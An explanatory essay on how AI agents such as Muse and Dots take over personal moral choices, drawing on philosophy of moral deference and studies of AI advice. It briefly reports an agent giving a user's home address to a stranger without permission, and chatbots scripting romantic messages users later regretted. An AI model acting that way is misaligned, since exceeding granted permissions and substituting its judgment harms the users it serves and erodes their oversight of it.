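# Keeping Moral Choices Your Own When an AI Agent Acts for You

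## What does it mean to delegate a personal decision to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as sending messages or buying things, rather than only giving advice. Delegating a decision means having someone or something else make it or carry it out. When people delegate to agents in private life, software handles matters they used to settle themselves or within the family, such as which present to buy or whether to accept an invitation.

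The Winnipeg Free Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses an email to illustrate the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot helps a user word a reply to a coworker. An agent could in principle read the coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the answer on its own. With a chatbot, the user still sends the reply herself, but an agent may send one in her name that she learns about only later.

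Most errands, such as renewing car insurance, have no moral side worth worrying about, and delegating them to software doesn't make anyone a worse person. But some personal decisions are also ways of treating other people, and it is less obvious what a person gives up by delegating those.

### Dots and Muse

Meta launched an AI agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched a rival called Dots three weeks later.

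Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as an agent that proactively suggests ideas and helps people meet their goals. Once a user has given it a goal, it can open a browser, fill in forms, make phone calls and negotiate for her. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) followed Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, who used Muse to cancel one subscription and bargain another down, saving about $500 a year. One version of Muse is free. By October 2026, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Regular use is probably lower. Some weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

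Dots are AI agents in ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month; until then they had required a $100 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. According to the Japanese launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026, *dots のご紹介*), a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and gradually learns its user's preferences and way of thinking. Users can also give it a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill so that it can flag a price rise and look for a better deal (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

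Both agents need other companies to give them access, and some refuse or restrict it. Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, and United Airlines has announced limits on agents' access to its systems, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

The two companies devote much of their advertising to saving money and time, but they also want their agents to help with people's relationships. The everyday tasks in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include a refund on a television and a volunteer event, where the dot spots a scheduling conflict and helps rearrange the shifts. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), which announces the agent's arrival in the European Union, suggests using it to find handmade gifts in Berlin at Christmas. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put relationships ahead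 of health and finances when he listed what an agent working around the clock would improve, in an essay quoted by the Winnipeg Free Press.

### The four parts of moral agency

Moral agency is a person's capacity to see what is morally at stake, judge it, act on that judgment and answer for the act. Philosophers also use the phrase when they ask whether a machine could be a moral agent, but that is a separate question, because software can strengthen or weaken a person's moral agency without having any itself.

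The definition has four parts. Noticing is seeing that a situation needs a response, such as when a friend has gone quiet since the funeral and somebody ought to call. Judging is working out what to do, which may mean weighing the call against the friend's wish for some peace. Acting is making the call. Answering for the act means taking the blame or thanks for it afterwards and being able to explain why you did it.

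People often do some of these without the others. Many notice that a friend needs a call and rightly judge that they should make it, but never do. Others call only because a calendar reminder went off, and the call may still help the friend.

### One week of delegated choices

Ruth, an invented user, has connected an agent to her email, calendar and bank card. In one week the agent picks a birthday present for her sister, answers a friend whose father has just died, accepts an invitation to help a neighbour move house, and divides the $1,000 she gives to charity every year. Each task mixes clerical work with a morally weighty choice, meaning one that affects what the user owes to others, expresses care for a particular person, or reflects the user's deeper values.

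When someone buys a present for their sister, the clerical work is comparing prices, making sure the parcel arrives in time, and paying. The moral part is thinking about what sort of year she has had, what would make her laugh, and whether she would rather have a visit.

The message to the friend involves hardly any clerical work. An agent can look up the date of the funeral and check how the family spells the father's name. The remaining choices (what to say, whether to phone instead, whether to offer to come round) are moral and depend on things Ruth knows about her friend but may never have typed anywhere.

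Answering the neighbour's invitation takes more than checking whether Ruth is free on Saturday, although it looks like the most clerical of these tasks. A yes commits her to an afternoon of carrying boxes, and the neighbour may then stop looking for other help. Whether she ought to say yes depends on what she owes him, who else could do it, and what she was keeping Saturday for.

With the donation, an agent can check that each charity is registered, make the payments and file the receipts for tax. The moral part is choosing the causes and how much each one gets. It can be hard to separate this from the administrative work. If Ruth asks the agent to rank charities by efficiency, somebody still has to choose how to measure efficiency, and the money will go to different charities depending on whether the measure is lives saved or low office costs.

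### Four degrees of delegation

How much of this Ruth gives up depends on how she uses the agent. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry on an earlier OpenAI product in a catalogue hosted at MIT, grades the product by the user's involvement. At level 2 the user and the agent can pass control back and forth, at level 3 the agent can ask for feedback, and at level 4 it can sometimes go ahead when no feedback comes. Those levels describe control over a task. For moral agency, it helps to ask instead what the user still has to do herself, which gives four degrees: the agent advises, drafts, acts after approval, or acts under a standing instruction. Ruth could handle the sister's present in any of these ways.

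| Degree | Noticing | Judging | Acting | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advises:** lists five presents | Ruth, unless the agent raised the matter | Mostly Ruth | Ruth | Ruth, with her own reasons |
| **Drafts:** fills a basket and writes the card | Ruth, unless the agent raised the matter | Shared, because the draft sets the substance | Ruth orders and signs | Ruth, with reasons that are partly hers |
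| **Acts after approval:** proposes one scarf, buys it on her yes | Often the agent | The agent proposes, Ruth accepts or refuses | The agent | Ruth, for a choice she confirmed |
| **Acts under a standing instruction:** sends something every year | The agent | Ruth, once and in general terms | The agent | Ruth, perhaps before she knows what it sent |

Most advice is as harmless as it looks in the table, but advice that nobody asked for can do the noticing for a person, even if the person still does everything else. Lindsey, the man in the NPR report, had asked Muse only to clear out old emails. It told him that some shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale and suggested asking for a price match. When the shop refused, it suggested wording for a one-time exception, and he got $54.11 back. Lindsey made the requests himself, but said he "never would have thought of it." With shirts,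 this help was simply useful. If Ruth's agent points out that a month has passed since the funeral and that she might write again, her friend benefits too, but Ruth is acting well on something she did not notice herself.

How much of a decision an agent takes over when it drafts a message depends on the task. Once Ruth has decided to help her neighbour, it hardly matters who words the reply. But choosing the words is most of what goes into a condolence message, so if she sends the agent's draft with only a comma changed, the agent has done much of the judging as well as the writing.

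Dots currently make purchases after the user approves them. The user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint. The agent has already decided which shops to search and what to leave out, and how much choice remains for the user depends heavily on how the agent presents the result. Steele reported that OpenAI told customers it expects them eventually "to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by approving them in advance within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods, settings that include nothing about the sister.

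When Ruth gives an agent a standing instruction, she decides before she can know the particulars. "Send my sister something nice every March, up to $80" will run even in a year when her sister is ill or the two of them have quarrelled. But someone who knows that she forgets to give may set up a standing donation after long thought, and the instruction will then carry out her judgment more reliably than she would month by month. A standing instruction suits a donation because the reasons for giving to a cause tend to change slowly. It is a very poor way to reply to a grieving friend, since nearly everything in the reply depends on who died and how the friend is taking it. The same degree of delegation can therefore be fine for one of Ruth's four tasks and wrong for another.

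The user remains formally responsible for the act, whatever she delegates. NPR found that the bank Wells Fargo has updated its terms so that customers who give an agent their login details are solely responsible for anything the agent does. Her ability to give reasons for the act is easier to lose. If Ruth chose the scarf from a list of five, she has something to tell the sister who asks what made her think of it. If the agent chose it under the standing instruction, Ruth might first have to look up what she sent. She might also notice mistakes too late. In The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026), Roy Ka-Wei Lee pointed out that a user can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, but an agent that misunderstands her could spend money or send an email before she realises anything is wrong.

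Users also don't always get the degree of delegation they chose. Meta says that Muse checks with them before sensitive actions, yet one user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. OpenAI lets users define what their dots may do alone, and promises in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) to "keep important decisions in your hands." That promise depends on which decisions count as important. A check that looked only for payments and private data could let an agent send a condolence message without asking the user.

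### How an agent differs from a human assistant

Executives have long had secretaries choose presents for their spouses. The first difference with an AI agent is the price. Most people can't afford a human assistant's salary, and those who can won't spend the assistant's time on every small kindness. Muse has a free version, and Dots is getting cheaper to run. According to OpenAI figures reported by Forlini, the company's GPT-6.2 Sol model does the more challenging everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra. When delegation is this cheap, money no longer limits it to the errands that matter least or take longest, so users have to set the limit themselves.

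A human assistant also goes home at night. If the friend's message arrives at eleven, Ruth either answers it herself or leaves it until morning, and in the meantime she may think of what to say. An agent is still available at that hour. OpenAI also advertises that dots find ways to help before the user asks. If they do, Ruth may never get to decide whether to hand the reply over.

A human assistant's reaction can also discourage someone from delegating a personal task. If Ruth asked her assistant to write to a grieving friend, the assistant might look surprised or say that this one ought to come from her. Ruth might keep the task because she would be embarrassed to pass it on. Developers train AI models to refuse some harmful requests, but a condolence note isn't harmful. They could train an agent to suggest a phone call, but Ruth need not feel embarrassed in front of software. For the same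 reason, someone who finds such letters very hard, and would be ashamed to show a colleague the attempt, may get help from an agent and write a letter they otherwise wouldn't.

A human helper usually sees only one part of a person's life. An accountant knows about the donation, a colleague about the diary, and the family about the sister's birthday. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes agents "built to handle everything", and one agent handles all four tasks in Ruth's week. It may notice things that separate helpers would miss, such as the neighbour moving on the day of the funeral. But if it tends to say yes to be agreeable, or to choose the safe, expensive present, that tendency will affect every part of her life, and there may be nobody else in a position to see the pattern.

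The same announcement has a section titled "Dots are an extension of you". If the agent were literally an extension of Ruth, like a pen, it would be doubtful that she is delegating at all. The comparison fits well when the agent carries out something she has already decided. If Ruth picks a scarf and the agent buys it, the choice is as much hers as if she had walked to the shop. The comparison fits less well when she has left the choice open. If she asks for "something nice" and a scarf arrives, she did not pick the scarf, however closely it matches her taste.

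## Why does it matter who decides, if the choice is just as good?

Suppose the agent buys Ruth's sister exactly the scarf that Ruth would have bought after an afternoon in the shops. It arrives on time and the sister loves it. Some philosophers would say that Ruth has still missed something, and others would call that belief a superstition about doing things yourself. This example rules out the objection that software will choose badly. It also sets aside moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, because that would affect only Ruth's later choices.

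### The argument from outcomes

The case for letting the agent choose goes roughly like this:

1. What matters morally about a choice is how it treats the people it affects.
2. People often treat others worse than they mean to, because they are biased, tired or short of time.
3. An agent that knows a user's values can act on them more reliably than she does.
4. Therefore, a user who cares about other people should let the agent choose.

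Bias and tiredness can distort people's moral judgment. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes an engaged couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's wealthier parents to pay a larger share of the wedding costs. The couple would save money if the answer were yes, so they have reason to distrust their own judgment, and they ask a friend. Sliwa compares such people to an overworked, sleep-deprived doctor who shows an X-ray to a colleague. Ruth, reading about the death of her friend's father at the end of a long day, may be in no better state than the doctor.

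Even Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, an essay against deferring to AI on moral questions, grants that an AI system can reason consistently without tiring. It also grants that people neglect scale and care more about one victim they can picture than about many they can't. These biases could easily distort how Ruth divides her $1,000.

Delegation may also free Ruth for other things. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher defends AI assistants on the grounds that thinking is hard and limited, so time spent on trivial matters leaves less for important ones. He adds that psychological research suggests people who are short of money or time think less well about everything else, and that an assistant could take some of the load off them. If so, handing over the insurance renewal may leave Ruth better able to write to her friend, which is a reason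 to delegate the errands but still write the letter herself.

David Enoch, another philosopher, comes close to saying that people have a duty to defer. As Knutzen explains in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Enoch argues that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, so it can be reckless to insist on judging for yourself when you have good reason to think someone else would judge better. The harm from insisting usually falls on other people. If Ruth knows that she forgets birthdays and writes clumsy letters but still wants to do everything herself, her sister and her friend bear the consequences.

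The premise that an agent knows the user's values needs qualifying. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about streets. He distinguishes two ways of relying on such an adviser. Someone might ask a priest to work out what her existing values imply, for example whether to lie to her parents when they ask if they were good parents, or she might take a new value from the priest on trust. Howell finds the second more troubling, though the first also bothers him when the person doesn't know which of her values the adviser used. Ruth is in roughly that position if her agent has picked up her preferences from her emails and purchases. The agent has also learned from what she did, and a busy person who has often given presents late may not think that is how she ought to act.

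Suppose, though, that the agent gets her values right. Three objections remain, and none of them depends on Ruth losing her skill.

### Acting for the right reasons

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and thought only the first acted with moral worth. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, adds a shopkeeper who may mean well but gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. Hills calls his action right but not morally worthy, because he didn't choose it for the reasons that make it right. He showed moral deference, which means adopting a moral judgment because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it.

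1. Acting well means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, a person has to grasp them.
3. Someone who merely defers does not grasp them.
4. Therefore, someone who acts on deference acts less well than she might, even when she does the right thing.

Hills describes moral understanding as a set of abilities, so grasping the reasons takes more than hearing them. Someone who understands why she should help her neighbour move can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, work back from the conclusion to the reasons, and do both in a similar case, such as when a different neighbour needs a lift to hospital. Just being told to help him would not give her these abilities.

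McGrath (2026) defends much the same diagnosis in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* and tests it on cases of artificial moral advisers. Williamson, one of her opponents, thinks the unease about deference is a parochial taste for autonomy that needs therapy more than a theory.

Sliwa thinks the unease about relying on moral advice comes from badly chosen examples. In one, a man called Sam sees a child drowning, can't decide whether a rescue is worth ruining his expensive suit, and phones a friend, who tells him to save the child. Sam's failing is that he had to ask. In one of Sliwa's own, more ordinary examples, Anna can't always tell when her emails sound rude, so she relies on a friend who is better at judging tone, and she may get better at it herself.

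Another critic, in *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that understanding is worth having but replies that something can fall short of an ideal without being bad. Hills herself concedes that some people would do better to find someone to tell them what to do, and to follow that advice. If understanding is an ideal, Ruth has a reason to work out for herself what she owes the neighbour, but other reasons can outweigh it, including his need for help by Saturday.

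*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a rival explanation of the unease, that moral deference looks suspicious because deferring to an equal does. If so, deferring to an adviser that plainly knew better would raise no special worry, which would help the case for AI agents. On McGrath's account, however, the adviser's wisdom makes no difference, because the person who defers still lacks the reasons.

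An agent might help its user understand a moral choice by giving reasons along with its verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when the exchange is cooperative and the hearer does more than defer. But users might not take up the reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments, mostly on everyday dilemmas such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 after finding that it would sell for $300 online. In the first, 189 people in the UK read AI-written advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. The advice swayed them about equally whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a human philosopher.

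In the second experiment, 490 people could question an AI adviser before it gave advice on the dilemma. For some of them, the researchers had set it up to answer with nonsense, and it told one person with idle teammates to try daily interpretive dance. Its later advice on the dilemma still swayed those participants about as much as the others. In the third experiment, good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, although absurd reasons seemed to put them off. The people who got good reasons may still have understood more. But if a bare recommendation changes minds just as well, an agent that explains its advice can't assume that users will need the explanation before they accept the advice.

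All of this concerns what a person believes, but an agent also acts. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats choosing an adviser to consult and authorising it to act as separate decisions, and the understanding argument applies to them differently. If Ruth has worked out why she should help and the agent only sends the reply, she is acting for her own reasons and using the agent as a tool. If the agent accepts the invitation while she is asleep, she hasn't even deferred to it, because she has no view about the neighbour and turns up on Saturday because it is in her calendar.

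Human helpers provide a test of the argument. Most people wouldn't object to a man whose wife chooses the presents for his nieces. He can't say why the youngest got a telescope, and if the girl finds out who thought of it, she will probably thank her aunt. Hills's view implies roughly that the uncle has done nothing wrong but earns less credit. A boss who tells his secretary to send flowers to a widow is still acting on his own reasons, since he had them before he gave the instruction. Donors who let a relief charity decide which village needs a well already know why people need clean water, so they are mostly deferring about facts, which Howell thinks is unproblematic.

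### Acts that have to come from the person

Few people mind about the telescope, but many would mind a best man who paid somebody to write his speech. Danaher uses that example, with a nod to the philosopher Michael Sandel, to show that some tasks seem to demand personal involvement. Evan Selinger made a related complaint about apps that text affectionate messages to a romantic partner on a schedule, and Danaher reconstructs it in steps:

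1. Some messages are valuable mainly because the sender is consciously thinking of the other person at that moment.
2. An automated message does not involve that moment of thought.
3. Therefore, automating such a message undermines its real value.

Danaher considers this about as close to an objection in principle as anyone is likely to find. A defender of outcomes can still hold that only the treatment of other people matters, and say that thinking about a bereaved friend is one way of treating her well. But then she has to accept that no agent, however reliable, can do that thinking on Ruth's behalf, any more than it can grieve on her behalf. The friend might never find out who wrote the letter, and it might still comfort her. But she values Ruth having thought of her, and a false belief that Ruth did so is a poor substitute.

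Selinger also objected that automated messages deceive. Danaher finds this weaker, because he could dictate several sincere messages to his partner at the start of the week and have an assistant send them at random times. Those messages are a borderline case for the argument about attention: he did think about her, although not when she received them. (How far the effort behind a message works as a signal of care is a separate question.)

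The argument also doesn't apply to many personal messages. If Danaher's partner asks him to text when he arrives, she wants to know that he is safe, and an automatic message is enough for that. The argument applies to "I love you" in some cases but not others, because the message sometimes matters as an expression of what he feels at that moment and sometimes for its sincerity and its effect on her. He recommends writing such messages yourself at least some of the time, so that the assistant never takes over completely.

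Danaher then raises what he calls the paradox of internal automaticity, a difficulty for anyone convinced by the argument. People do a lot without thinking, including saying "I love you" back. If absent-mindedness doesn't spoil the spoken reply, it is unclear why an app should spoil the text. One could concede that the thoughtless reply is defective too. *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity* (2019), a response to Danaher, challenges the paradox itself. The two cases plainly differ in at least one way, since a man who answers out of habit is in the room and can notice if his wife is crying.

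Cases in which people delegate to other people both support the attention argument and complicate it. A widow may be content with a sympathy card that a managing director's secretary wrote, because she never expected him to think about her. She would mind if her brother had someone else write his. Couples are harder to explain. When one spouse writes a card and signs for both, few recipients object, although the other spouse may not have thought about them. Perhaps this is because someone in the household did think of them, and because they assume the couple talked. If an agent writes the card, perhaps nobody whose name is on it thought about the recipient. Delegating to a charity is consistent with the argument, since a family that gets a mosquito net from a stranger doesn't expect the stranger's attention.

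### Whether the life is still one's own

A user could understand the reasons for everything her agent does, write her own condolence letters, and still feel after some years that her life was going on without her. Danaher gives this worry the following form:

1. Meaning and fulfilment depend on autonomy and responsibility, that is, on pursuing goals of your own and being responsible for what you do.
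2. Widespread use of AI assistants undermines both.
3. Therefore, widespread use undermines meaning and fulfilment.

Danaher sees two ways in which AI assistants might undermine a person's autonomy. They can cut the link between what the person chooses and what happens, as when a man takes credit for vacuuming that a robot did on its automatic cycle. They can also structure the options from which the person chooses. Danaher tests the worry against three conditions for autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz: a rationale the person can understand, enough worthwhile options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He finds that assistants meet these conditions fairly well. Someone who follows a recommendation can usually still say why she trusts its source, and filtering helps people who face too many options. Manipulation concerns him more, because most assistants come from for-profit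 companies, but he notes that nobody forms their preferences entirely on their own.

Danaher was writing about assistants that mainly made recommendations. Muse and Dots also act, so the broken link between choice and result deserves more weight now than he gave it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models, borrows the term "sourcehood" for the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of her actions. Its designers think a person's sourcehood could be reduced if, after one brief exchange, she lets a model make a decision such as whether to quit her job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes where this might eventually lead, with a person keeping nominal authority over her decisions but having no moral connection to the result.

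In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025), Green argues that setting the goals isn't enough. People who choose only the ends and leave every means to AI become "enslaved masters", dependent on it for everything except their initial wants. This is exaggerated for someone whose agent renews her insurance. It fits friendship much better, because there the means carry much of the meaning. Nearly everyone wants to support a friend through a death in the family, but how Ruth does it makes her the particular friend she is.

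Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher, thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how a fair observer, whom he called the impartial spectator, would see it. The Cosmos Institute argues that someone who asks ChatGPT what to do has moved the spectator outside herself and receives a verdict she used to form on her own. Much of the essay is about habits that only practice can build, but part of its argument holds even for a person whose skills never fade. If Ruth thinks of backing out of the neighbour's move, imagines how that would look to a fair bystander and feels ashamed, she has judged herself. If the agent tells her that a fair bystander would disapprove, she learns what the bystander would think without having judged herself.

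That contrast is a little overstated. The spectator develops through dealings with other people, as the Cosmos Institute acknowledges, and people have always asked their friends whether they behaved badly. A friend's opinion becomes part of Ruth's own judgment when she uses it to re-examine her conduct, and an agent's opinion could too. The danger is that she accepts the agent's opinion and stops examining her conduct herself.

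Marriage is a hard case for the view that delegation makes a life less one's own. Spouses leave whole areas of life to each other for decades, such as the money or the dealings with both families, and few people conclude that either is living somebody else's life. They chose each other, they talk, and each keeps plenty to do. But if a man's secretary picked his presents, wrote to his friends, decided which invitations he accepted and gave his money away, many people would find his life sad without being able to say which of these arrangements was wrong. Their objection is to how much he delegates in total, so it can't show that Ruth should have bought the scarf herself. It is also easy to ignore, because each new task she hands over looks as harmless as the last.

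### Setting a policy once

Giving a standing instruction can be an exercise of moral agency to a high degree. The forgetful donor who sets up a regular payment has noticed a fault in herself, judged what to do about it and acted. Making a good rule also takes the ability to carry reasons over from one case to similar ones, which Hills puts near the centre of moral understanding.

An instruction counts as the user's policy, though, only if it settles some of the user's choices. "Accept when a neighbour needs help and I'm free" settles what Ruth will do in a range of cases. If she instead tells the agent "Do whatever I would want", she leaves all the judging to the agent and decides only to trust it.

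A policy also covers only the sort of case its author had in mind. Ruth was thinking of sofas and lifts to the station. If the neighbour asks her to tell his landlord that he doesn't keep a dog, the rule may produce a yes, but she never judged a request like that. Only the agent is there to notice the difference, and if it stopped to ask her, it would give the decision back to her.

A policy can also become less the user's own over time, as she forgets her reasons for it. Howell imagines a person with "moral amnesia" who discovers that he used to think abortion wrong. It would be odd for him to readopt the belief on his former self's authority, though he could sensibly relearn a forgotten name that way. A user whose agent follows a rule she made years ago, for reasons she can no longer recall, has a mild version of this condition. Knutzen makes a similar point about other people's testimony.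 It matters fairly little if someone first believes that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong because a friend says so, but there is something disappointing if the friend's word is still her only reason 20 years later.

Knutzen also grants that reflection takes time people could spend on other good things, so a donor needn't re-examine her direct debit every month. It remains her policy as long as she knows it is running, could say what it is for, and would change it if she changed her mind. Once those things stop being true, the charity still benefits, and the money still counts in full under the argument from outcomes, but the payment reflects a judgment she used to hold.

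### What makes a choice morally weighty

The subject of a decision is only a rough guide to its moral weight. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI, lists warning signs that a user is handing over too much, including delegating decisions about relationships, career or ethics, and having AI write a dating profile or texts to a partner without real input from the user. But sending a partner a flight number involves no moral judgment worth protecting, and a grocery order might involve one if the user has lately begun to wonder whether she should eat meat. The arguments about delegation depend on features that a decision on any of these subjects could have or lack.

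A choice carries moral weight when someone has a claim on the user and could fairly ask for her reasons. This follows from the argument about understanding. If Ruth lets the neighbour down, he deserves a better explanation than "my agent declined", and she can give him one only if she considered his claim. A choice carries more weight when it depends on comparing people's claims than when it depends on facts an agent could look up.

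The argument about attention adds choices where the other person wants the user to do the thinking. A fair test is whether the recipient would feel let down on learning of the agent's part in it. The grieving friend probably would, but the neighbour wouldn't as long as Ruth herself had decided to come.

Other choices matter because they settle what the user values, whereas most choices only apply values she already has. The argument about whose life it is supports this, as does Howell's distinction between getting help with your own values and taking on new ones. When Ruth decides that she cares more about preventing malaria than about the local theatre, she is shaping the person her agent will later act for. Small choices can add up to the same effect. If an agent quietly accepts or declines every invitation for a year, it will have greatly influenced who her friends are.

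High stakes for other people, by contrast, strengthen the argument from outcomes and are a reason to get help, because a tired or biased decision then does more damage. Suppose Ruth has to decide whether her father should move into a care home. He has a claim on her, he would want to know that she had thought about him, and her choice will partly reflect how she means to live. But guilt and exhaustion could badly mislead her. She has good reason to let an agent compare the homes, question her reasoning and even recommend a decision, and equally good reason not to let it sign the papers without her.

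## Which personal decisions do people hand over, and which do they want to keep?

People might already keep morally important choices for themselves and delegate only the rest, in which case the arguments about delegation would matter less in practice. Researchers have studied what people ask AI systems to do and have asked people what they would be willing to delegate. The results are hardest to reconcile for choices involving friends and family.

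### What people ask Claude to do

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including project lead Mrinank Sharma, were at Anthropic. In these conversations, which predate Muse and Dots, Claude mostly gave advice or wrote drafts.

The researchers wanted to know how often AI leads people to believe, judge or act in ways that don't fit the facts or their own values. Because they usually couldn't tell someone's values from a transcript, they rated conversations for disempowerment potential, meaning the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who could easily mislead patients because they depend on the doctor for both treatment and an understanding of their own illness. Whether patients are actually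 misled depends on how the doctor behaves.

One of their examples shows all three kinds of distortion. A woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might tell her that the area is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there (reality distortion). It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife even though she doesn't believe they matter more (value judgment distortion). Or she might be short of time and ask it to write her public comment, which then fails to express her position (action distortion). In Ruth's week, the main risks are the last two.

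AI models did the rating because no one could read 1.5 million private conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user meant harm, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as the user expressing regret. It then summarised the conversations, and software grouped similar summaries.

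These rates are rough. To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for related factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a generous test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated mild conversations as moderate would pass, and several of the main findings count everything from moderate upwards. Action distortion was also one of the harder things to rate. In a separate test, the screening model screened out about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

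Opus found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate potential was much more common and varied widely by subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Users relied on Claude's judgment most in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where morally weighty choices are common.

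Action distortion potential is rated severe only when a user outsources many decisions in several areas of life, so the severe rate is little help in estimating how often people hand over a single choice that matters. Someone who had Claude write one condolence letter to her closest friend would get a much lower rating, even if she didn't change a word.

### Scripted messages and regret

Action distortion potential most often took the form of complete scripts, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to say to someone they were romantically interested in, often over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users left most of the judging to Claude, sending each text with few changes or none and then coming back for the next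 one.

Opus detected signs of an actual distorted action in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached them on, and many regretted it straight away. The summary of this group illustrates what users said with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which may not be anyone's exact words. Many of the messages led to rejection, a worse quarrel or the other person blocking the user.

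"It wasn't me" sounds like a complaint about authorship, which fits the worry that delegated acts stop being one's own. But people also disown a message more easily when it goes badly, and the transcripts can't show whether these users would have felt the same way if the message had won the person back.

The researchers think 0.018% is probably an underestimate. Opus could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Someone who regretted a break-up text might tell a friend instead, or never connect the trouble that followed with the text. The ratings of potential could overstate the problem, because a conversation can count towards action distortion potential even when Claude writes a message that expresses exactly what the user means.

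In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential of any kind got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This matters if developers train models on such ratings. Approval fell well below average when there were signs of a distorted action, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. Presumably users who regretted a message knew that something had gone wrong, while those with false beliefs didn't.

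### Do people act on the advice?

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with people to ask what they had done after talking to an AI, which transcripts rarely show. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Most participants discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

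Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question reported following the AI's advice. In the control group, whose chatbot gave some advice about hobbies without being instructed to, 59.5% also reported following it. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how readily people say they followed any advice. Some participants may also have misremembered, or said they followed the advice to please the researchers.

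Still, more than 60% of people reported following the advice even when it was high-stakes, as judged by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. People who found the advice surprising were somewhat more likely to follow it, which suggests that it didn't just repeat their own plans. But the trial didn't measure how many people weighed the advice themselves and how many just followed it.

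People who got advice on a personal question felt no better than people who chatted about hobbies. Right after the conversation, they reported slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported a greater improvement than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

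This is weak evidence against the argument from outcomes. It comes from one conversation, and a good decision about a parent's care might leave a person no happier. Luettgau and colleagues also measured only the well-being of the person who asked, so their results don't show whether a decision was good for the parent.

They also found that people followed the advice slightly more often when the model had personal information about them (77.7% against 73.6%). An agent with access to someone's email would have far more of this information. Frequent use may matter too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some of the chatbots had information from earlier sessions or a long questionnaire, and others had none about the user. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information,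 but repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the AI seemed.

### What people say they would delegate

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. In the averages below, 0 means none of the task and 4 means the entire task.

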